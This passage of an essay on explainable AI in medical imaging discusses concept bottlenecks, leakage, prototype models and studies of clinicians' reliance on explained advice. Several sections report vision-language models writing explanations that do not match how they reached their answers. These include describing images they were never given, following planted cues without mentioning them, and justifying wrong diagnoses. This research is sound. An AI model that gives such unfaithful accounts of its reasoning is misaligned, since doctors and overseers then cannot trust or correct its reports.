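Some designers avoid the problem by making the map part of the calculation. *MedicalPatchNet* divides a chest X-ray into patches, scores each patch separately and combines the scores, so the map shows what each patch contributed. Its AUC on the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues used was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network. However, the model cannot compare distant parts of the X-ray. That could matter for an enlarged heart, which radiologists recognize by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest.

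## Explanations by concepts, examples and words

With a heat map, people have to guess what the model detected in the coloured area. Other explanations are meant to identify it by naming a concept such as "irregular border", showing a similar patch from a training image, or giving reasons in sentences. Some of these explanations come from models that are interpretable by design. The best-known argument for building such models starts from an objection to post-hoc explanation in general.

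### The case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that sensitive decisions should use models people can read. If a simpler model built to explain a black box matched it in every case, a hospital could use the simpler model instead. Otherwise, some of its explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one patient in ten.

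A second model built to explain the first could match all of its predictions and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both factors correlate with race in the data she studied, so a second model could use race to reproduce many of the predictions and give "because they are black" as the reason. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.

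She also objects that heat maps for different answers can look alike. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" was essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Rudin's argument works best against an explanation that stands in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as how much covering one area of the image lowers the score, can be exactly true while leaving out everything else the model does. Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" is therefore too strong, because some are only incomplete. But a radiologist who asks why the score is 0.87 usually wants more than a list of such facts, and a short summary that goes further risks being wrong in the way Rudin describes.

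Rudin suggested a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. The effect of either rule would depend on how often an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

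Rudin calls it a myth that models must be less accurate to be interpretable. This is her answer to the usual objection that interpretable models would miss more diagnoses. In her main example, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

She also gives a general reason to expect such results. A limited dataset usually permits many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls this group of models a Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the group, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. This is a good reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given task.

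Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables whose columns have meaningful names. For images, she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is harder to define. Recent experiments with concept bottleneck models test the trade-off on images more directly. These models first score named concepts, then compute the answer from those scores.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained two kinds of classifier on the features from each of four pretrained image networks. One classified images directly from the features, and the other had to use concepts as an intermediate step. They tested both on photographs from 100 classes and tried four ways of scoring the concepts.

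| Image network | Accuracy without concepts | Accuracy with concepts (best of four) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 91.30% | 90.12% | 1.18 points |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 92.22% | 0.50 points |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | 0.42 points |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 0.42 points |

Picking the best of four results makes the bottleneck look slightly better than it is. With ResNet, the least suitable way of scoring concepts reduced accuracy to 85.56 per cent. The loss of accuracy was also much larger on a harder collection of photographs of places, where a ResNet bottleneck reached 35.44 per cent and the direct classifier 47.33 per cent.

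In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared bottlenecks with black boxes on six image collections. The bottleneck matched the black box on most of them, beat it on flowers, and came within two points on dog breeds and skin lesions. The black box was weak on skin lesions, which made it easier to match. On skin lesions, the bottleneck also needed 135 concepts to reach 90 per cent of its own full accuracy, and more than twice as many to reach 98 per cent. Higher accuracy may therefore require a longer explanation, and a dermatologist could not check 300 concepts during an appointment.

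A single image can need far fewer concepts. The bottleneck could stop adding concepts once it was confident enough. It needed only two to pass 90 per cent confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95 per cent on one of a polar bear.

These results show that a readable final step can lower accuracy only slightly, but not that the loss is always negligible. A difference of 0.42 percentage points means 42 more errors in 10,000 images, which is worth accepting only if the people who read the concepts catch more than 42 errors that they would otherwise have missed.

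### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Nguyen and colleagues summarize the design as x → c → y, where x is the image, c is the list of concept scores and y is the label. An image network computes the concept scores, usually between 0 and 1. A second and much simpler model then computes the label from those scores alone. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the second model can be a weighted sum followed by the sigmoid function σ:

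P(y = 1) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

Suppose a model for melanoma uses two signs that dermatologists look for. An atypical network is an irregular mesh of brown lines, and a blue-white veil is a hazy, bluish film over part of the lesion. For one patient, the image network gives "atypical network" a score of 0.9 and "blue-white veil" a score of 0.8. The weights are 1.5 and 2.0, and the constant b is −2.0:

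1.5 × 0.9 + 2.0 × 0.8 − 2.0 = 0.95

The sigmoid function turns 0.95 into a probability of about 0.72. The doctor can see that the veil contributed 1.6 to the sum and the network 1.35. If the doctor looks again and decides that the "veil" is only a reflection from the lamp, they can set its score to 0. The sum becomes 1.35 − 2.0 = −0.65, and the probability falls to about 0.34.

Here the explanation is part of the calculation, so it always accurately shows how the concept scores produced the diagnosis. Because a concept can have a negative weight, the explanation also shows evidence against a diagnosis, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. And the doctor can correct one mistaken finding without rejecting the whole prediction.

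The step from the image to the concepts is still a black box. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) trained a model for this step on experts' labels for seven signs, including the pigment network and the blue-white veil. The model reached an average AUC of 0.849 on new images, where 1 would be perfect. The doctor can follow the arithmetic and still get the wrong answer if the veil score is wrong.

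Expert labels are also expensive. A cheaper approach is to have a language model list the concepts, then use a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to score how well each image matches each concept. But bottlenecks built without expert labels can give odd explanations. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives several examples for skin lesions. In one model, the concept that contributed most to a prediction of melanoma was "cancer", which only restates the diagnosis. Another model predicted a vascular lesion mainly because of "NOT dryness or scaling" and "NOT hair follicles". In a third, whose concepts were found with a sparse autoencoder and named afterwards, the two leading concepts for melanoma were "magnesium" and "ted".

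AnyBottle also takes its candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder, but keeps only a small selection, built by repeatedly adding the concept that best accounts for the remaining disagreement with a black-box model. Software proposes names for the selected concepts only at the end, when there are few enough for a person to check. Stammer and colleagues warn that if the black box relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it.

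This qualifies Rudin's claim that an interpretable model would have exposed the scanner shortcut that Zech and colleagues described in pneumonia detection. A bottleneck would expose the shortcut if its list of concepts included "portable scanner" and somebody read the list. But if a concept named "opacity" responded partly to the scanner, the model would look sound.

### Leakage

Researchers use the term leakage when a concept score carries information that its name does not suggest. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes it as predicted concept values encoding more than the probability that the concept is present.

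Suppose melanoma is more common among the older patients in the training data, and age is not one of the model's concepts. Training rewards the image network for passing on anything that improves the final diagnosis, so the network might learn to give the same veil a score of 0.8 on skin that looks old and 0.6 on skin that looks young. Both scores seem to mean "probably a veil". But with the weights above, the older patient's probability of melanoma is 0.72 and the younger patient's is 0.63. The doctor would attribute the difference to the veil, although it comes from age.

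Leakage is most likely when the concepts leave out something the task requires. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts found in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode this information in its score for grade. This creates an "illusion" of interpretability that could make the model unsafe for clinical use.

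*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that hidden information also makes corrections less reliable. If the doctor sets the veil to 0, they also delete the hidden information about age, so the new probability reflects more than the change they meant to make.

One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before computing the diagnosis. Both patients in the example would then have a veil score of 1. This reduces leakage but does not remove it, because the image network can still score a borderline veil above the threshold more often for older patients.

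Tapli and colleagues demonstrated an extreme failure by replacing the concepts in a common type of bottleneck with random strings of letters and, in another test, with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85 per cent of the photographs correctly.

This happens because both steps in these models, from features to concepts and from concepts to label, are linear. With two features, f₁ and f₂, and two concepts, A = f₁ + f₂ and B = f₁ − f₂, a classifier that adds the concepts gets A + B = 2f₁, which a black-box classifier could compute directly from the features. Calling A "beak" or "jurisprudence" makes no difference to the answer. When Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear function to the concept step, random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts now mattered.

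Swapping in irrelevant concepts is therefore a useful test for any bottleneck and a minimum requirement, like randomizing a network's weights to test a heat map. Tapli and colleagues say their improved models still need checking for leakage, so some of the accuracy in the table above may not come from the named concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies that critics have not made clear how leaky models are less interpretable. It examines a bottleneck with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values, which have plenty of room for extra information. By the usual measures, such as how accurately the model predicts the named concepts, well-built leaky models kept all the properties associated with interpretability.

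That criticism of the measures is fair, but a doctor can apply two more practical tests, checking whether a score means what its name suggests and whether correcting it has the expected effect. The invented veil score fails both tests. Unnamed values are less misleading if the model outputs their total separately. A line such as "other features: +0.7" would show the doctor how much of the result the named signs don't explain.

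### Prototype models

Some findings are easier to show than to name. Prototype models explain a prediction by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop. It works as follows:

1. An image network turns the image into a grid of cells, each containing a list of features.
2. During training, the model learns a set of prototypes for each class. Each is a list of features linked to a patch of a training image, such as the head of a blue jay.
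3. For a new image, the model compares each prototype with every cell and keeps the best match. The similarity score s is higher when the two lists of features are closer together.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results for each class: w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Suppose a skin lesion has similarities of 4 and 2 to two melanoma prototypes, with weights of 1.0 and 0.5, for a melanoma total of 5. It also has a similarity of 3 to a prototype for harmless moles, with a weight of 1.0, for a total of 3. The usual way to convert these totals into a probability gives e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³), or about 0.88 for melanoma. The doctor sees the matching patches side by side and can object that two of them look nothing alike.

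As Rudin emphasizes, the similarities and weights are the model's actual calculation. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But the model compares lists of features, and two patches with similar features may not look similar to a person.

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) tested this with image changes too small for people to notice. These changes could make a properly trained ProtoPNet find its prototypes in arbitrary parts of an image, which shows that the network can rate image regions as similar when they look different to a person. The experiment does not measure how often the explanations mislead in practice, because ordinary photographs rarely contain such carefully chosen changes.

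Even a match that looks convincing may be hard to interpret. According to *This looks like what?* (2025), people find that some prototypes do not resemble the patches they match, and a similarity score does not show whether colour or shape was responsible. This could be a serious problem for skin lesions, since a pink tint across the photograph affected several classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited. Two patches might match because the same camera took both. *This looks like what?* suggests changing one property, such as colour, and checking whether the match remains.

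As with Grad-CAM, a cell can depend on pixels outside its own square, so the displayed patch can be in the wrong place. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) measures this misplacement by altering images and comparing the similarity maps before and after. Additional training made the maps more consistent.

### Testing a finished model for a concept

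Hospitals often have to use a model that is already trained. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) is a post-hoc method that measures how sensitive such a model is to a concept the user chooses, as Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*.

To test whether a blue-white veil affects a network's melanoma score, a developer collects images with and without one. The developer runs them through the network and finds the direction v, within one layer's activations, that best separates the two groups. For each melanoma photograph, the developer then calculates whether a small step in direction v would raise the melanoma score. If it would for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen groups of images shows whether 0.8 is higher than chance would produce.

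TCAV gives a global explanation, which suits a developer or regulator better than a doctor assessing one patient. Like a gradient map, it describes only how the model's output responds to small changes, and it can find a shortcut only if somebody has already defined that shortcut as a concept.

Mirhaji and colleagues developed a more ambitious post-hoc method and illustrated it with bees. Experts write rules for each species, such as a green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs and no fuzzy body hair. Separate predictors estimate which features are present, and the software chooses the rule that best fits those estimates and the classifier's answer. They state that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's decision process. The rule explains why an expert might give that answer, which can be useful for teaching, but the classifier may have relied on something else, such as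 the flower behind the bee.

### Reasons written by vision-language models

Many newer systems can explain an image in fluent sentences. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and replies in text. In LLaVA-Med, a medical example, an image network turns the X-ray into lists of numbers, and a small connecting layer converts them into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model then produces its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token depends on the image x, the question q and all the tokens so far:

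P(t₁, t₂, … | x, q) = P(t₁ | x, q) × P(t₂ | x, q, t₁) × …

The word "lung" is very likely to follow "There is haze at the base of the right", regardless of how the model arrives at its diagnosis. Training usually rewards text that resembles expert writing, that people rate highly, or that ends in a correct answer, without checking whether the text matches the calculations inside the network. A model can therefore learn to write good radiology prose without learning to describe those calculations.

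If a model gives its answer before its explanation, the explanation cannot have contributed to the answer. Many models now write their reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. The answer can then depend on that reasoning, but the model may still reach it from the image and the question alone.

*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) presents a model trained first on examples of step-by-step reasoning and then with rewards for identifying the right abnormalities. The paper states that the model's written reasoning can "reveal why a conclusion was reached" and where uncertainty remains. The training could well make the reasoning more like a radiologist's. But the rewards it describes are for identifying the right abnormalities, and a correct list does not show that the written steps produced it.

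### Taking the image away

A simple test is to ask a model about an image without supplying one. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with questions from 20 categories, including medicine. On average, the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described nonexistent visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from missing images, it tended to diagnose disease, including melanoma and heart attacks.

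The researchers then tested four models on six standard sets of image questions, half of them medical. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy. Guessing explains some of this, but performance fell markedly when the instructions said the image was missing and asked for a guess. The models were therefore using clues in the questions, which they used less when openly guessing.

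In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations of the X-rays, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

A detailed and medically plausible description of an X-ray is therefore no evidence that the model used the X-ray. But the experiments do not show that models ignore images when they have them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the model's response with the image, M(x, q), to its response without it, M(∅, q). It treats a match only as an indirect sign that the model did not use the image, because the same answer could come from the image in the first case and from the question in the second.

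A more targeted test removes only the evidence that the explanation cites. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) describes software that automates this test. The software collects the model's answer and explanation, identifies the visual concepts the explanation mentions, removes or changes those concepts in the image, and scores how well the new answer and explanation fit the edited image. For example, if a model gives "haze in the right lung" as its reason for diagnosing pneumonia, the software would remove the haze and ask again.

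Ding and colleagues found substantial gaps across several models on 120 questions about everyday photographs. A larger version of the study, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), used 300 verified tests, including driving scenes, and found substantial failures in every model it evaluated. An unchanged answer can still be correct. If a patient has haze in both lungs, the image still points to pneumonia after the software removes the haze from one, but it is harder to defend a model that still describes the removed haze.

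### Planting a misleading cue

Researchers can also add a cue that should not affect the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) did this in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around one option, and others were in the image, such as a thicker box around one object. Each question had a version where the cue favoured the right answer and another where it favoured the wrong one. If a model's answer switched with the cue, its explanation should have mentioned the cue as a reason.

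Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the cues much more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and hardly ever mentioned the thicker box.

The same study tested biases the models had already learned. In one collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair is more common among women, and the models' predictions of hair colour varied with gender. Many explanations mentioned gender, but none gave it as a reason. When the models classified birds pictured on land or water, however, their explanations often cited the background. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable. If so, written explanations are least informative about influences such as sex or skin colour, which a patient would most want to know about.

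Mentioning a cue is also different from resisting it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, about the colours of polygons. They took 50 scenes it had answered correctly and added marks to each image pointing to a wrong answer. They then added a text hint pointing to the same wrong answer.

| Misleading cues | Wrong answers that followed the cues | Explanation mentioned a cue | Explanation mentioned no cue |
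| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks in the image | 44 of 50 | 4 | 40 |
| Marks in the image and a text hint | 49 of 50 | 43 | 6 |

Someone who judged the model by its openness would prefer its behaviour in the second row, where it made more mistakes. Most explanations that mentioned a cue were also incomplete, with 35 of the 43 mentioning only the text. When the model was asked to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues, the number of wrong answers that mentioned no cue fell from 6 to 0 on 40 matched scenes, but the model still followed the cues in 39 of them.

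The rates differ widely between models. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, followed the image marks in only 8 of 48 scenes. It followed the combined cues in 24, and its explanations mentioned a cue in all 24. Rahimiakbar and colleagues used small models and artificial scenes, so their figures do not predict how a large medical model would behave. The pattern is still a concern for X-rays, where the typical shortcut is a mark in the image and the explanation would have to mention it without prompting from the text.

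### When the words carry the decision

A model's written reasoning sometimes affects its answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on questions about radiology images. Each edit changed one clinical detail, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, so that the reasoning implied a different answer. They then made the model continue from the edited text as if the text were its own.

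When researchers edited the models' written reasoning, LLaVA-Med changed its answer to the one the edit implied in 73.5 per cent of cases, and MedGemma did so in 61.6 per cent. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3 and 55.9 per cent. A test that puts the edited reasoning into the question can therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its own written reasoning.

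This is the best evidence that a chain of thought can affect a model's answer, but it concerns only the link from the words to the answer. A model could make up findings and then closely follow the reasoning it wrote about them, and both models relied on the text even more when Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a grey square. Both also responded least to edits that swapped left and right, a distinction that matters a great deal in surgery.

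In the melanoma bottleneck, changing the veil score from 0.8 to 0 always lowers the sum by 1.6, because the diagnosis depends on the image only through the concept scores. In a vision-language model, the answer can depend on the written findings, on the image directly, or on both, and the balance can vary between patients. So a doctor who corrects a sentence in the explanation can't calculate how the answer should change.

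*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tested whether people and vision-language models follow the rules they state for their own judgements, and found that only the people did. The task was designed to keep difficulty from being mistaken for unfaithfulness. The result suggests that one possible defence of the models is too generous to them, namely that doctors also give reasons after the fact, which nobody can check against the doctor's brain. However, the task was far simpler than a diagnosis, so the result is only weak evidence of how faithfully radiologists explain difficult cases.

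Developers could combine fluent text with a bottleneck. A vision-language model would fill in a fixed list of findings, such as "fluid around the lung: present", and a separate program with no access to the image would calculate the diagnosis from the list. The doctor could correct a finding and see exactly what changed. The findings could still be wrong or leak other information. To check for the worst kind of leakage, developers could replace the findings with irrelevant terms and retrain the system, as Tapli and colleagues did. If the system remained just as accurate, the diagnosis would not depend on what the words mean.

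## What explanations do to the decisions of human supervisors

The third premise of the argument for transparency is that supervisors make better decisions when they see the explanation. Even a faithful explanation does not guarantee this, because a supervisor may ignore it, misread it or feel reassured just because it is there. Testing the premise requires observing people's decisions with and without explanations. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) note that researchers rarely do this with the people who would use the system in practice.

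### How an explanation is supposed to help

A radiologist who sees a model's pneumonia score of 0.87 can over-rely on the model by accepting its answer when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its answer when it is right. An explanation is supposed to reduce both errors. A heat map that highlights the hazy patch in the lung should encourage the radiologist to accept the finding, while one that highlights a metal marker in the corner of the image should make them suspicious. This can work only if explanations of wrong answers tend to look different from explanations of right ones, and if the radiologist notices the difference.

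Explanations can also make people follow advice more often, whether or not the advice is right. Suppose supervisors make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model that gives the right advice in 80 of them. Without explanations, they follow 85 per cent of the right advice and 30 per cent of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 92 per cent of the right advice and 60 per cent of the wrong advice. Rejecting wrong advice on a yes-or-no question always leads to the correct answer, so the supervisors make about 82 correct decisions either way.

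| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed right advice (correct) | 68 | 73.6 |
| Rejected wrong advice (correct) | 14 | 8 |
| Total correct | 82 | 81.6 |
| Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | 12 | 6.4 |
| Followed wrong advice (over-reliance) | 6 | 12 |

Average accuracy barely changes, but errors from following bad advice double from 6 to 12. A hospital that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations made no difference. But if most of the wrong advice involves missed cancers, and most of the right advice that doctors used to reject concerned harmless findings, the explanations have made care worse.

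The result depends on how good the model is. If p is the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice that people follow and b the share of wrong advice that they follow, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

In the example, explanations raise a by 7 points, which adds 5.6 correct decisions, and raise b by 30 points, which removes 6. The same change in behaviour would produce 3.3 more correct decisions with a model that is right 90 times in 100, but 7.8 fewer with one that is right 60 times in 100. An explanation could therefore help at the hospital that developed the model and do harm at another where the model performs badly.

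To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare a model's explained advice with the same advice without an explanation. If doctors do better with an explained model than with no model, the advice alone might account for the whole gain.

### Favourable ratings and few tests of safety

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. It counts 861 clinicians, although this figure seems to include 118 participants in one study whom the review elsewhere describes as non-experts. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten evaluators or fewer.

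Among the studies that measured each outcome directly, 25 of 33 reported that explanations had a positive effect on clinicians' understanding, 24 of 33 on their trust, and 20 of 22 on usefulness. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, meaning whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two of them found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

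In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the model 86 per cent of the time, even on cases chosen because the model misclassified them. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to counter over-reliance.

Ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. Another study in the review checked how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six types of model output and found that they often understood less than they thought. A clinician who overestimates their understanding would rate an explanation as clear and still misuse it.

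Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk. (These add up to 52, but the review covered 51 studies, so they may have counted one twice.) They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, so some of the 31 may be well designed but too small to support firm conclusions. None of the studies followed clinicians over a long period, and the reviewers found almost nothing on what happened to patients.

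The review looks more encouraging on diagnosis itself, with positive effects in 23 of 34 studies. But some of these studies do not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the model's advice. In one experiment listed as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw SmoothGrad heat maps. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, and the further 0.8 points were not statistically significant. When the heat maps prompted a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time.

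In another study from the review, 45 emergency department physicians used a model with Grad-CAM heat maps during their routine work, while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This result does not isolate the effect of the heat maps, since the model's advice had no effect either. It suggests that people may respond less to a model at work than in an experiment, where they have little other information. However, another study in real clinics, across three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis, so the emergency department result may not be typical.

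### What explanations add to the advice

Four more recent papers allow a direct comparison between explained and unexplained advice.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 skin lesions, half of them melanomas. They first saw only the model's answer. In a later phase, they saw the same images with an explanation that named a sign of melanoma or of a harmless mole and marked where it was.

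In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimate fetal age from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a prototype model's estimate, and then with the model's explanations as well.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 difficult cases from a short description and at least one scan. Each radiologist was randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning.

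The largest study is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In another, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a vision-language model.

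The following table separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Differences are in percentage points of accuracy unless otherwise stated, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| Supervisors and task | Explanation | AI alone against no AI | Explained AI against no AI | Explained AI against AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | heat maps | +5.2 | +6.0 | +0.8* |
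| Dermatologists, melanoma | named signs and their location | not tested | not tested | +2.8 |
| Sonographers, age of fetus | prototypes | 7.8 days less error | 9.2 days less error | 1.4 days less error* |
| Radiologists, difficult cases | step-by-step text | +5.0* | +12.2 | +7.2 |
| Lay people, melanoma | written reasons | +4.8 | +7.7 | +2.9* |
| Primary care physicians, skin diseases | written reasons | +25.8 | +17.7 | −8.1* |

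Results were favourable in every study that included a comparison with no AI. The results in the last column are much weaker, with only two significant gains, both of which need qualifying.

The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent with explanations. On 16 images, that is less than half an extra correct answer per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. They all saw the model's advice without explanations first, so some of the gain could come from practice or from seeing the images a second time. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this but cite evidence that physicians are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before. The dermatologists also disagreed with the model slightly less often when it gave explanations (in 95 of 753 recorded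 cases, compared with 109), so part of the gain may come from agreeing more often with a model that was usually right.

In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's step-by-step advice was right in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for its plain answers, a difference of one case in 20. If the two formats were otherwise right on the same cases, this could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background, the 7.2-point difference fell to 7.0 points and was no longer significant at the usual threshold.

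Step-by-step text can also help by giving doctors a medical argument they can check, which has little to do with transparency. One case was a 59-year-old woman with a tumour behind one eye and others in her liver and spine. GPT-4's reasoning included the fact that she had been blind in that eye for years, which suggests a long-standing melanoma of the eye. A radiologist can check that fact in the notes and judge whether the inference is sound. The hint would be useful even if it played no part in how GPT-4 reached the diagnosis. The experiment is therefore better evidence that doctors benefit from good medical arguments than that they benefit from knowing how a model works.

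Individual results in the sonography study varied widely around the average. One participant agreed with the model on 49 per cent of images before seeing explanations and on 98 per cent afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97 per cent to 69. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would improve. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate average benefit. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally work out the age from measurements rather than by eye.

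### When the advice is wrong

Xu and colleagues gave every lay participant correct advice on ten images and wrong advice on two. This let them measure separately how each kind of explanation changed participants' accuracy when the model was right and when it was wrong.

| What lay people saw | Change when the advice was right | Change when the advice was wrong | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
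| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The order of the rows is the same in every column. As in the invented example, the explanation that helped most when the advice was right also did the most damage when it was wrong. Compared with the bare answer, written reasons added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same with a different model, written reasons would give the better average as long as the model was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. The model in the experiment was right 83 per cent of the time, so the reasons improved the average, but a person who receives wrong advice is still worse off with them.

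A classifier made the prediction, and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote a justification for it, so the written reasons were not faithful explanations. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described signs of melanoma, such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and the written ones readily persuaded lay people even when the dermatologists had rated them poorly.

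A defender of the third premise could reply that the experiment only shows the danger of plausible but unfaithful text, and that a faithful explanation would have exposed the classifier's mistake. This objection is fair for the last row of the table but weaker for the Grad-CAM maps, which come from the classifier and still did not protect people from its errors.

Specialists can also follow bad advice. In a mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), 92 radiologists made 2,760 assessments. They were right 78 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The number of errors did not differ significantly between those who saw no explanation, those who saw a heat map and those who saw a heat map with numerical details, even though the radiologists consulted the heat maps often, frequently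 before looking at the suggestion itself. The researchers had made the explanations by hand, so the result concerns how people respond to heat maps in general, not the quality of any particular method.

Explanations can also raise confidence without improving judgement. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which six clinicians became more confident in the model's predictions, whether correct or not, after seeing concept scores and prototypes.

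This tendency exists even without explanations. *Do as AI say* (2021) found that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human colleague. An explanation therefore has to overcome an existing habit of agreeing with advice, but most explanations give reasons to agree.

### When doctors reject right advice

Under-reliance may be at least as harmful as over-reliance, which gets most of the attention. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. Fifty radiologists and 75 novices, who were medical trainees or physicians from other specialties, looked for bleeding in the brain on 50 CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the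 model's prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80 per cent of cases.

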